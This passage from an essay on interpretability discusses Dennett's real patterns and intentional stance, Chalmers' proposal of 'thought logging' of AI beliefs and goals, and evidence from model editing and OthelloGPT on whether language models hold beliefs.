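The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a middle view, in which a pattern is real if using it to describe a system is shorter than listing every detail and still lets us predict much of what the system does. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A "glider" is a group of five cells that regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps, we could update every cell of a 200-by-200 grid 400 times, or 16 million updates in all. We could also divide 400 by four and move the glider 100 squares along the diagonal. This shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but it works too often to be an accident.

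On Dennett's view, several descriptions of a network can be right, as pluralists hold. But he is closer to the realists in holding that whether a description predicts enough to justify its length doesn't depend on our preferences. The contrived alignment maps fail his test because they are as long as the table of results they reproduce. Parasite features are harder to exclude, because the map that made Llama carry a 7 also worked on new sums. There is therefore a real pattern in how Llama responds to swaps, though probably not in how it adds without intervention.

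*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) uses Dennett's idea to defend linguistic theory, arguing that grammatical structure can be real in a brain or a neural network that has no hard-coded circuit for it. The philosopher Raphaël Millière is sympathetic but thinks this may understate what mechanistic interpretability could reveal about how a network solves a linguistic task. The paper replies that the evidence may not show clearly which algorithms are the real ones. The work on agreement gives each side some support. Pythia-1B developed a clear route through one head, but the rules of grammar predicted its verbs at least as well before that route existed as after.

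### Should we explain AI systems by their beliefs?

Dennett applied the same reasoning to people. He imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he wrote that they would be missing "something perfectly objective" if they didn't also see us as having beliefs and desires. A researcher who knows every weight in a network is in a similar position to the Martians. This reasoning could make it too easy to find beliefs, even in a thermometer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Dennett therefore required that talk of beliefs explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

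In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we need explanations of this kind for AI. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since it might believe that a war has broken out or have a war as its goal. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and probability estimates. To avoid the question of whether machines have minds, he includes generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees.

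Existing methods fall well short of such a record. A probe needs labelled examples of each proposition in advance, SAE entries mostly stand for single concepts, and neither method has clearly identified a system's goals. A critic might object that we don't need attitudes if we know the algorithm. Chalmers concedes that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but he thinks that people may be unable to follow it, that it can miss generalisations, and that it doesn't give the system's reasons. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist and claims only that attitudes are useful for many purposes.

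They also lead to predictions we can check. A belief should affect every answer it is relevant to. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as it would if it believed the tower was there. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. This failure is surprising if the model believes that the tower is in Rome, but not if the edit only made the model more likely to write "Rome" after the tower's name.

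The evidence from OthelloGPT is also mixed. If researchers change its representation of a disc from black to white, it chooses moves that suit the altered board, as we would expect if it now believed that the disc was white. But if it always chose moves by consulting its beliefs about the board, it should work out the board first. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that from about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the right board. The evidence also depends on which games the model was trained on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that a version trained on random legal games rarely favours illegal moves, with an average probability that stays below about 7 per cent for most of the game. It also recounts earlier work on a version trained on championship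 games, which could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board, as someone with a belief about the board would not.

Attributing goals to the model works less well here than attributing beliefs. The version trained on random games gives every legal move about the same probability, which a player who wanted to win would not do. We have no evidence for the alternative goal of making legal moves beyond the fact that it makes them.
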